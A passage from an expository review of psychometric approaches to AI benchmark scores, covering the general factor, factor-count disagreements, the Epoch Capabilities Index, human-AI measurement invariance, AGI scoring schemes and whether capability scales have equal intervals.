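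His own results don't support this explanation. When he fitted a version that allowed for the levelling off but left out size, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because he changed the scale of the scores, not because he accounted for size. The new factors could also correlate with one another, so a general factor might lie above them, as it did above Thurstone's primary abilities. Kearns reports that his model predicted unseen sets of problems better than a rival based on principal components, but the difference was not statistically significant.

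The general factor could be real even if it correlated perfectly with network size. If larger networks are better at something that every test requires, then size is a cause of general ability, and controlling for it removes part of what the researcher wanted to measure. But size could also improve many unrelated skills at once, just as a larger encyclopaedia tends to have better articles on both botany and opera. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart by controlling for size.

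Hardy and colleagues analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and found that model size is more consistently related to the general factor, which is what the benchmarks have in common, than to the raw scores. They measured how stable the effect of size was across benchmarks, architectures and contributors. On a scale from 0 to 1, the stability was 0.97 for the general factor and 0.53 for raw scores. One would expect this if size mainly affected something the benchmarks share, but also if the encyclopaedia explanation were right.

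### Epoch's single scale

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Anson Ho and colleagues combined results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models. It addresses the problem that old models are rarely tested on new benchmarks, while new models get nearly full marks on old ones.

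The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score 50%, one with 150 should score 73%, and one with 130 should score 27%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on both models' benchmarks.

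Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?* that this method assumes a single dimension. It would produce a ranking even if models had quite different strengths, so the existence of the index is no more evidence of one underlying ability than that of Υ. Epoch has checked the assumption separately and found that benchmark scores correlate well even between different subjects. A principal component analysis by Epoch's Greg Burnham also found a smaller second component, which he called "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it. Models that scored high on this component were better at acting as agents, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall level would suggest.

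With a second component like this, the index will be wrong about a model's particular strengths. It would overestimate how well a typical Claude model does on a new mathematics benchmark and underestimate how well the model does on a new test of agents, even if the model's overall score were accurate.

### Why studies find different numbers of factors

Published analyses have found between one and eight factors. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2026, Aviya Maimon and colleagues found eight.

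| Study | Models | Tests | Rule for keeping factors | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Parallel analysis | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and a threshold for total variance | 8 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

A battery of tests has as many components as tests, but most are too small to matter. Researchers measure a component by its eigenvalue, which is the amount of variance it explains when each test has a variance of 1. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, because such a component explains more variance than a single test does. The rule keeps too many components when the sample is small. If 60 models took 44 unrelated benchmarks, chance correlations alone would produce roughly 18 components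 with eigenvalues above 1. Finding eight components in a sample of this size is therefore weak evidence for eight abilities.

To allow for chance, parallel analysis generates random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all those in the random data. The result depends on sample size. With thousands of models, chance correlations are tiny and even a minor component passes, which helps explain why Kearns kept five components.

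With a small sample and a strong first factor, parallel analysis can easily miss a real second one. In Zhu's data, the eigenvalues for the 12 benchmarks add up to 12, and the first is 9.53, which leaves 2.47 for the other eleven. The second was 0.91, but the threshold for keeping it was 1.57, almost two-thirds of the remainder. A different criterion, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity, selected four factors for the same 96 cases.

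A better approach is to compare how well specific theories predict new data. Hardy and colleagues did this for six possible structures, using answers to individual questions. The last column gives the probability that a structure's predicted chance of being correct is higher for a randomly chosen correct answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Structure | Misfit (lower is better) | Accuracy on held-out answers |
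|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six factors with a general factor above them | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Six correlated factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor plus six correlated specific ones | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure, in the last row, fitted best but predicted badly, which suggests that it partly fitted chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues preferred a general factor with six unrelated specific factors, because this structure predicted best on a combination of measures and fitted nearly as well. It resembles Spearman's account, except that whole benchmarks, not just single tests, have their own specific factors.

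Six uncorrelated factors predicted held-out answers equally well by this measure, though they ignore every connection between benchmarks. This is probably because a model's other answers on the same benchmark already predict the held-out ones well. The general factor is needed to explain why the benchmarks correlate, but it adds little to predictions when those other answers are available. The poor result for six correlated factors is puzzling. A general factor above six others is a restricted version of the same structure, and with thousands of models, removing the restriction shouldn't make predictions so much worse. The estimation method may be partly responsible.

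Whichever factor structure they used, Hardy and colleagues found pairs of questions that were more closely related than the factors could explain. Such questions partly duplicate each other, so a benchmark with a thousand questions may provide much less information than a thousand independent questions would.

### Newer models and benchmarks of paid work

The studies of model size relied mostly on models that anyone can download. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish the number of parameters, so Zhu used release dates instead. He used the scores shown on 6 July 2026 on the public leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model in the same way. The leaderboard listed a model separately for each reasoning setting tested. After he excluded models and benchmarks with few scores, 421 entries and 12 benchmarks remained, but only 96 entries had scores on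 all 12.

Four of the benchmarks represent economic work. One compares models' output on professional tasks, another has them complete tasks in a command line, and two test agents that use tools to deal with customers. Zhu wanted to know whether these measure anything that academic tests miss, and he fixed his hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the scores.

The first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variance across the 12 tests. The average rank correlation was 0.79, and if every pair of tests were correlated at that level, the component would account for (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12, or 80.8%. A small difference is expected because the component comes from correlations between scores, not ranks. By the same formula, 79.4% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78. At that level, two benchmarks would rank two randomly chosen models in the same order almost 80% of the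 time.

To study the effect of release date, Zhu used a different statistic. He extracted three factors and calculated the first factor's share of the variance that all three explained together. This share was 74.5%, which corresponds to 65% of the total variance because the three factors leave some of it unexplained. He then predicted each benchmark score from the release date, subtracted the prediction and repeated the analysis on what was left. The first factor's share of the explained variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

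The fall of 14.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7, so removing the effect of date might have left the share unchanged, slightly increased it or nearly halved it. Zhu had predicted a fall of at least 15 points and reported that the prediction was not met. He also disclosed that he had chosen the 15-point threshold because he misread Kearns as showing that correcting for size had cut a factor from 72% to 41%.

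Two results give stronger reasons to doubt the statistic itself. When Zhu kept only one entry per model, which removed 7 of the 96 complete entries, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 90.2%. A figure that changes this much when seven entries are removed is weak evidence about the structure of AI ability. The first factor also predicted held-out benchmarks poorly. It explained only 11% of the variation in economic scores, while a plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%. A good measure of what the benchmarks have in common should have done about as well as the average. The 79.4% figure doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on extracting three factors.

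### Predicting a missing benchmark

Zhu's prediction test is more informative. He left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted models' scores on it from their scores on the other eleven. One method used only a model's average on the eleven, while another used its scores on three factors. He recalculated the factors each time from part of the sample and tested the predictions on the rest, so that the scores he was predicting couldn't influence the method.

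With linear methods, which use a weighted sum of the factors, the three factors explained 81% of the variation in the economic benchmarks, compared with 77% for the average. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower (interval 0.019 to 0.055), with each benchmark's total variance set to 1. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for the fourth. Two, four or five factors also did better than the average.

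Tree methods, which repeatedly split the models into groups and make a separate prediction for each group, gave the opposite result. Their error was larger with three factors than with the average, by 0.23 in one version and 0.18 in the other. Zhu puts more weight on the linear results because linear methods had smaller errors. That is reasonable, since 96 entries are few for a method that keeps dividing them, but the advantage of several factors still depends on the choice of method.

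The linear result doesn't show that economic work requires a separate ability. The same three factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks slightly more on average. A regression on three factors can also give more weight to benchmarks that resemble the missing one, whereas an average weights every benchmark equally. For instance, the battery contained two command-line benchmarks from the same family, so when Zhu left out one, the other was still available. He acknowledges that leaving out all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test.

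The results therefore agree better than Zhu's contrast between structural and predictive tests suggests. One number summarises most of the differences between these models. The other differences are too small for parallel analysis to detect in 96 entries but large enough to improve a prediction slightly. The average will usually be enough to compare a model from 2025 with one from 2026, but the remaining differences matter more when choosing between two models released in the same month, because much of the shared trend disappears.

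### Did the general factor rise and fall?

Krakauer claims that the general factor has weakened over time. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, though more than half of the scores were missing. He calculated the first component separately for each of four periods, using four benchmarks (general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and programming).

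| Period | Models | First component | Second eigenvalue, as printed | Second eigenvalue, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.83 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.41 |

The printed figures for the last period can't all be right. Four benchmarks have a total variance of 4, so a 64% share is 2.56, and adding the second eigenvalue of 1.88 gives 4.44, which is more than the total. The software probably divided by the number of models, n, in one step and by n − 1 in another, which inflates every eigenvalue by a factor of n/(n − 1). With four models, the correct figure would be 1.88 × 3/4, or 1.41. The same correction turns 0.28 and 0.49 into the values Krakauer gives in an appendix. It also brings the second eigenvalue for the earliest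 period below 1, so Kaiser's rule would no longer suggest a second factor there. Elsewhere he attributes 28 correlations to six benchmarks, which have only 15 pairs. The 28 come from a different set of eight benchmarks.

The sample for the last period is a much bigger problem than these small errors. Even if four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component would account for an average of about 60% of the variance among four models and about 72% among three, because chance correlations are large in such small samples. The 64% at the end of the series and the 79% at the start are therefore close to what chance would produce. A correlation of 0.43 among four models has a 95% interval from about −0.91 to 0.98, so the data are compatible with almost any structure and don't show that the general factor had vanished. Krakauer himself calls the result for the last period descriptive.

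His evidence for a decline is stronger in the two middle periods. With a benchmark of graduate-level science questions added, the first component fell from 92% in the earlier period to 77% in the later one, with seven models in each. In both periods, the component was larger than chance would explain. He attributes the fall to developers taking different approaches after a time when they all trained larger versions of similar networks.

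Krakauer does not rule out a simpler explanation for the weaker correlations in the later period. The earlier period covers 13 months and the later one six, so the earlier models probably differed more in overall ability. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80%, which left less room for the better models to outscore the others on the easier benchmarks. Both differences weaken correlations, as they do in studies of highly able people. Krakauer recognises that benchmarks distinguish less well between models as scores approach 100%, but his comparison doesn't correct for this.

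When he added the models one by one instead of separating them into periods, the first component of the four benchmarks always explained more than 90% of the variance, and 93% by the end. This analysis has the opposite weakness, because the large gap between old and new models dominates it. He also reports that the general factor "rotated" when a Chinese model, DeepSeek V3, entered the five-benchmark analysis, and calls this his most consequential result. The rotation was 6.4 degrees, which means the cosine similarity between the old and new weights was 0.994 out of a possible 1. The benchmarks therefore counted towards the general factor in almost the same proportions as before.

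Removing the effect of release date helps show how much progress over time inflates the general factor. In the five-benchmark analysis, Krakauer found that date explained 47% of the variation in scores on school arithmetic and 72% on graduate-level science. If date were the only link between these two benchmarks, they would correlate at √(0.47 × 0.72), or 0.58. After he removed the trend, the remaining variation in their scores still correlated at 0.47, the lowest figure for any pair. The share of variation explained by the first component of all five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%. Models that scored above the trend for their release date on one benchmark therefore usually did so on the others too.

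### Why removing the general factor leaves negative correlations

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs between abilities. He removed the first component from the scores on the five benchmarks and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24.

A result like this follows from arithmetic. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average. Suppose a model scores 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 standard deviations above the mean for all models. Its average is 1.0, so the leftovers are 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 and −0.4. Two are negative even though the model is above the mean on every benchmark. Each model's leftovers add up to zero, so a positive one has to be balanced by negative ones.

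The average correlation is negative because the leftovers always sum to zero. If the leftovers on each of the five benchmarks have variance v, and the average covariance between two benchmarks' leftovers is c, the variance of the sum is 5v + 20c, because there are 20 ordered pairs. This variance must be zero, so c = −v/4 and the average correlation is −0.25. For K tests with equal weights, it is −1/(K − 1). The average would still be −0.25 if the skills specific to each benchmark were unrelated, with no trade-offs between them.

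An average of −0.24 is therefore not evidence of trade-offs. The individual correlations may be more informative. The leftover correlation was 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and 0.53 between school arithmetic and programming, so the benchmarks in each pair seem to share something besides the general factor. The strongly negative correlations between the two pairs are largely a consequence of these positive ones, because if two of the ten correlations are that high, the other eight have to average about −0.45 to keep the overall average at −0.25.

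If improving at one task made models worse at another, we would expect some negative correlations after adjusting only for release date, since that adjustment does not force the scores to balance. Krakauer's date-adjusted correlations were all positive, from 0.47 to 0.90. Hardy and colleagues offer better evidence for some trade-offs. They found that certain kinds of further training can raise scores on one benchmark while lowering them on another, and that improvement with model size on one benchmark is sometimes associated with worse performance on another.

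### What makes benchmark scores rise together?

Researchers often cite shared training data to explain why language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. Most developers train on overlapping collections of internet text, and Krakauer suggests that this may create correlations without any shared mechanism inside the models. However, text that all the models learned from can't explain why some score higher than others.

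The correlations can arise because some models learn more from that text than others. Suppose a fixed share of the internet is about medicine and another fixed share is computer code. A developer who doubles the amount of training text doubles both, and the model may improve at medicine and programming even if the two skills use separate parts of the network. A model's general factor score would then partly reflect the size of its developer's budget. Thomson's sampling model, which has many independent elements, would also be consistent with this explanation if more training strengthened elements of every kind.

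Common methods have a similar effect. When developers all use the same methods and differ mainly in how much data and computing power they use, their models should lie close to a single line from weak to strong. When one developer concentrates on reasoning and another on agents, the models spread out around the line and the general factor weakens. Krakauer explains the fall he reports this way, which is plausible, though his evidence is thin. The same explanation would also account for why one company's models stand out on Epoch's second component.

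Developers also know which benchmarks their customers and rivals will look at. If a company works to raise its scores on all of them, its model will do well on all of them, and the correlations between scores will reflect the company's aims as well as the model's abilities. Test questions that leak into the training data can also raise scores together if they come from many benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues found that information about who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variation relevant to rankings, more than the model's architecture did. That category also covers differences in training and record-keeping, so it doesn't measure deliberate optimisation alone.

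None of these analyses can separate the causes, because they all compare finished models that differ in many ways. But developers can run experiments that would be impossible with people. They could train two copies of a model, identical except that one receives extra mathematics problems, and test both on mathematics, law, history and programming. If only the mathematics scores improved, the benchmarks would seem to depend on separate skills that normally grow together because developers increase everything at once. If the other scores also rose, roughly in proportion to their loadings on the general factor, a shared ability would be a much more likely explanation.

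## Comparing humans and AI systems on one scale

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the same is true of language models, but this doesn't show that a single factor describes both groups. Suppose that scores on puzzles and science questions correlate at 0.5 among people and at 0.5 among models, with a standard deviation of 1 on each test in each group. If people average 1 on puzzles and −1 on science, and models average the reverse, the correlation in an equal mixture of people and models is −0.25. Higher puzzle scores then go with lower science scores in the mixture, even though they go with higher science scores within each group.

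Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, expects that if people took AI benchmarks and language models took IQ tests, a general factor would still appear but be much weaker. His reason is that people and language models each show a general factor only because human brains resemble one another, as do language models.

### When equal scores mean different things

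To compare the abilities of two groups with one test, researchers need measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard definition. If X is a test score, ξ (xi) is the ability behind it and g is the group a test-taker belongs to, then

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ),

where F is the distribution of scores. In words, test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any given score, whichever group they come from.

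Memorised answers can make the same test score indicate different levels of ability in a person and an AI system. Suppose a student and a language model are equally good at mathematics, and each can work out four of ten competition problems. The model has also memorised published answers to three of the others, so it scores seven and the student scores four. Among people, a score of seven would indicate a better mathematician than the student, but the model is no better.

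Sühr and colleagues write the score on question i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where αᵢ is a baseline, λᵢ is the question's loading on the ability and εᵢ is noise. For a memorised question, the baseline rises to full marks and the loading falls to zero, because the answer no longer depends on ability. Researchers can estimate these quantities separately for people and for models and compare them. If only the loadings match, an extra point means the same gain in ability in both groups, but a person and a model with equal scores may still differ in ability because the baselines differ.

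*Psychometric Alignment* (2024) proposes a simpler check that estimates how hard each question is for people and for models, then correlates the two sets of difficulties. In simulations with 50 questions, the correlation fell as more questions differed in difficulty between the groups, even when the groups had similar abilities.

Similar average scores can't replace such checks. In one sample, people's averages on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Personality tests reverse the scoring of some questions, so if half are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything gets 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average of 3 falls within the human range, even though its answers don't depend on the questions. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) adds that the definition of invariance assumes both groups have the trait.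 If the check fails, the model may lack the trait, or the test may measure something else in models.

A model that answers more law questions correctly than a lawyer is better at answering those questions. Measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups, matters when someone infers from this that the model has more of the ability that makes a good lawyer. Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop evaluating AI with human tests and develop tests specifically for AI, but that goes too far if the question is only how well a model does the task.

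### Four axes in place of one

The Epoch Capabilities Index places AI models on a single scale. In September 2026, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published a version that adds nine groups of people, from average people to committees of experts, and treats each group as another test-taker.

A single axis could not fit both humans and AI systems, because a test-taker placed higher on it should do better on every benchmark. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate science questions hard, while many models show the reverse. In the lab's data, average people scored 77% on ARC-AGI and 99.9% on VPCT, a set of visual puzzles. Highly educated people working outside their own field scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate science questions on which guessing would give 25%. If people beat a model on puzzles and the model beats them on science, one axis cannot reproduce both results.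 For its one-axis version, the lab dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy, including ARC-AGI and VPCT, which removed much of the evidence against a single ranking.

The lab then modeled each test-taker as having four abilities. Each benchmark has a difficulty and four positive weights, and a test-taker's expected score depends on the weighted sum of its abilities, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its skills at once, much like the bottlenecks in process overlap theory, but the calculation did not converge.

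| Axis | Benchmarks that define it | People and the best models, around 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Models probably above average people but below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | Graduate science, chemistry and biology questions, FrontierMath | Models above every human group, with a probability of 85 to 95% |
| Agentic capabilities | Long tasks, such as software engineering and remote work | Models about level with skilled generalists |
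| Legacy QA | Older question-answering tests | People ahead, but no leading model has taken the tests that best define the axis |

The models' lead on science benchmarks partly reflects broad recall. On one set of chemistry questions, people with chemistry doctorates scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The lab notes that such benchmarks reward recall across a whole field more than the ability to do research.

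The lab compared the versions by using each to predict held-out scores, then summing the log probability densities that version gave to the true values. Four axes beat one by about 1,000 on this measure (standard error 33) and beat three by 191. The nine human groups supplied only about fifty scores, so most of the improvement probably came from better predictions for models. This is consistent with Zhu's finding that several factors predict models' scores slightly better than an average does.

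### How firm are the human positions?

The lab had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-takers and benchmarks, or about six scores per test-taker. Many combinations of abilities and weights fit such sparse data equally well, and repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The lab therefore added two assumptions. The first was that experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists on every axis, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that each new model in a family is likely to improve on the previous one, though the data could override this. Repeated runs produced the same axes only when the lab made both assumptions.

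These assumptions account for little of the improvement in prediction, since four axes without them did only about 107 worse. But they matter for the human groups. The lab assumed that generalists don't outperform experts at any skill, so its index can't reveal a skill where they do.

Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly by putting them much lower on the agentic axis. Those four fitted the scores as well as the other six. In those four, the best models will soon overtake every human group on agentic tasks but are still below average people in fluid intelligence. It is therefore unclear from the data whether models had passed the average person at abstract puzzles by September 2026. The models' positions may also be out of date already, because the lab's cut-off date was two days before ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

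More human data would help this comparison. The lab lists no human scores for the three benchmarks that best define the agentic axis. The human VPCT score comes from three volunteers. On one hard mathematics benchmark, the only score for skilled generalists comes from a computer science student who didn't especially like mathematics.

The method also gives each benchmark the same difficulty and weights for people and models, so it assumes measurement invariance, given the four abilities, without testing it. If models had memorised some of the science questions, this would raise their estimated scientific ability. Testing the assumption would require enough human scores to estimate the weights for people separately.

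### Scoring AI on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the structure of human abilities instead of deriving one from the scores of a mixed population. It defines artificial general intelligence as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It adapts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model into ten categories, each worth 10% of the total score.

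| Category | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total (%) | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every category, so it ranks higher under any positive weights. But its distance from 100% depends on the weights. GPT-5 would score 63% if the total left out memory storage (the ability to retain new information from recent experience) and 42% if storage counted for a third of the total. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among many and that the total could mislead. They recommend also reporting the score in each category, because a system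 that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would have a form of amnesia.

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that the ten categories omit six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of 16 human abilities, which gives those six a weight of zero. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with using categories that psychologists had established before the dispute about AI, which makes it harder to pick categories that favour a particular system. But it adds that how to adapt the tests and set the weights are discretionary choices that need to be disclosed. Full marks represent a proficient adult, and a model gains nothing by exceeding that level, so the total counts its weaknesses relative to people but not its advantages.

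An average score can also weight some subjects more than others without anyone intending it. Sühr and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a popular benchmark with 1,763 law questions and 303 chemistry questions. A plain average over all its questions gives law almost six times as much weight as chemistry, though nobody has argued that law is a better sign of general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, but their average lets strong abilities make up for a missing one. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, therefore averages the ten scores in other ways, using an earlier version of the results in which GPT-5 scored 58%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, gives 16%. The harmonic mean, which penalises low scores more heavily, gives 0%. Fourati prefers to average the results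 of a range of such formulas, which gives 24%.

These figures depend heavily on GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces that score with a tiny positive number. The published 16% uses one-millionth of full marks, while using one-hundredth would give 39%. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose to 30%, the ordinary average would rise only from 58% to 61%, but the geometric mean would rise from 16% to 55%.

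Fourati cites the ARC-AGI-2 scores of two versions of GPT-5, about 10% and 18%, to support the 24% figure. This support is weak because an easier or harder set of puzzles would have given different percentages. Averaging a profile still requires choosing weights, and also deciding how far strengths can make up for weaknesses.

### Rating what each task demands

Someone who wants to know whether a system can do a particular task may not need an average. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes ADeLe, a method that compares a system's abilities with the demands of the task. Eleven of its 18 scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, namely a question's length and how unusual it is.

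A language model follows written instructions to rate each question on every scale, from 0 to 5 or above. In a classic test, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it. A question based on this test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. The first version covers 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Zhou and colleagues plot a system's success rate against the demand level on each scale and estimate its ability from the curve.

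In their simplified example, a system has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the task demands level 4. Comparing averages would suggest that it should succeed, since its average ability is 2.25 and the task's average demand is only 1.25.

The scale for unusual questions also helps detect memorisation. If a system succeeds on familiar questions but fails on unfamiliar ones that are otherwise equally demanding, it probably relied on memory.

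The ADeLe Team reports predictions for 15 language models on kinds of task not used to fit the predictions. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method assigned a higher chance of success to the first 73 to 85% of the time, depending on the model. The team also listed the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks was meant to measure and the abilities it required. In the best case, 40% of the abilities on either list appeared on both, and for nine benchmarks the lists did not overlap. Axes named after benchmarks, like those in the four-axis index, may therefore have misleading names.

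The team chose its scales in advance, so they don't depend on which models it tests. Factor analysis can't detect an ability that all or none of the models in the sample have, just as it can't detect a module that all mice share. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so a factor analysis of similar models would miss one of the largest differences between them and people.

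But choosing scales in advance requires judgement. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative for AI systems, while Hendrycks and colleagues give them a fifth of the total score. The 15 profiles also cover only language models. To add people, researchers would have to give them the same questions and check that the ratings predict people's mistakes as well as they predict the models' mistakes, which is again a test of measurement invariance.

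### Better, but by how much?

Lewis also argues that no scale of AI capability has equal intervals, a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank all systems. On a thermometer, which does have equal intervals, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase as the step from 20 to 30. But if one student gets six answers right out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not 50% better.

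The Epoch index appears to have equal intervals because of the curve that converts capability into scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit of capability each. Lewis points out that a straight line, cut off at the top and bottom, fits the benchmark data about equally well. On that line, the first rise counts for about 1.5 times as much capability as the second.

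The research organisation METR measures AI systems by time horizon, the length of task they can complete with 50% success, based on how long the task takes a human. Lewis cites horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 ranks higher whether progress is measured in minutes or in doublings, but its gain looks much more dramatic in minutes. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than all earlier AI progress on that scale, but it is only about 1.3 doublings.

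Lewis accepts chess ratings as a partial exception. At any level, a 100-point lead gives a player about a 64% chance of winning, and being good at chess is almost the same thing as winning. Mathematical ability is different from answering test questions, so the odds of a correct answer don't provide a scale for it.

Lewis's argument works better against scales of general capability than against scales with a stated purpose. For a firm that pays for each completed task, a rise in a system's completion rate from 50% to 60% is worth as much as a rise from 60% to 70%, even if the two rises don't reflect equal gains in intelligence. Lewis recommends measuring specific effects, such as economic ones. He also thinks people can sometimes compare large gaps without a scale. For example, they can tell that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is.

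An ordering alone can still show which of two systems is better at something and whether the best model has passed a group of people. It can also show that models that rank high on one benchmark tend to rank high on others. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't affect these conclusions, because it leaves ranks unchanged. Conclusions about the number of factors are less secure, since Kearns's dominant factor disappeared when he changed the scale of the scores.

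An ordering can't show whether progress is speeding up or how far models are from people. It also can't support forecasts such as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's estimate that models will reach expert level on the fluid axis by spring 2027. The lab extended a straight line to get that date, and stretching parts of the axis would bend the line without changing the order. Orderings on several axes can rank a person against a model overall only if one of them is at least as good on every axis. In the lab's results, the best models were ahead of experts in science but behind them on abstract puzzles, so neither ranks above the other overall.
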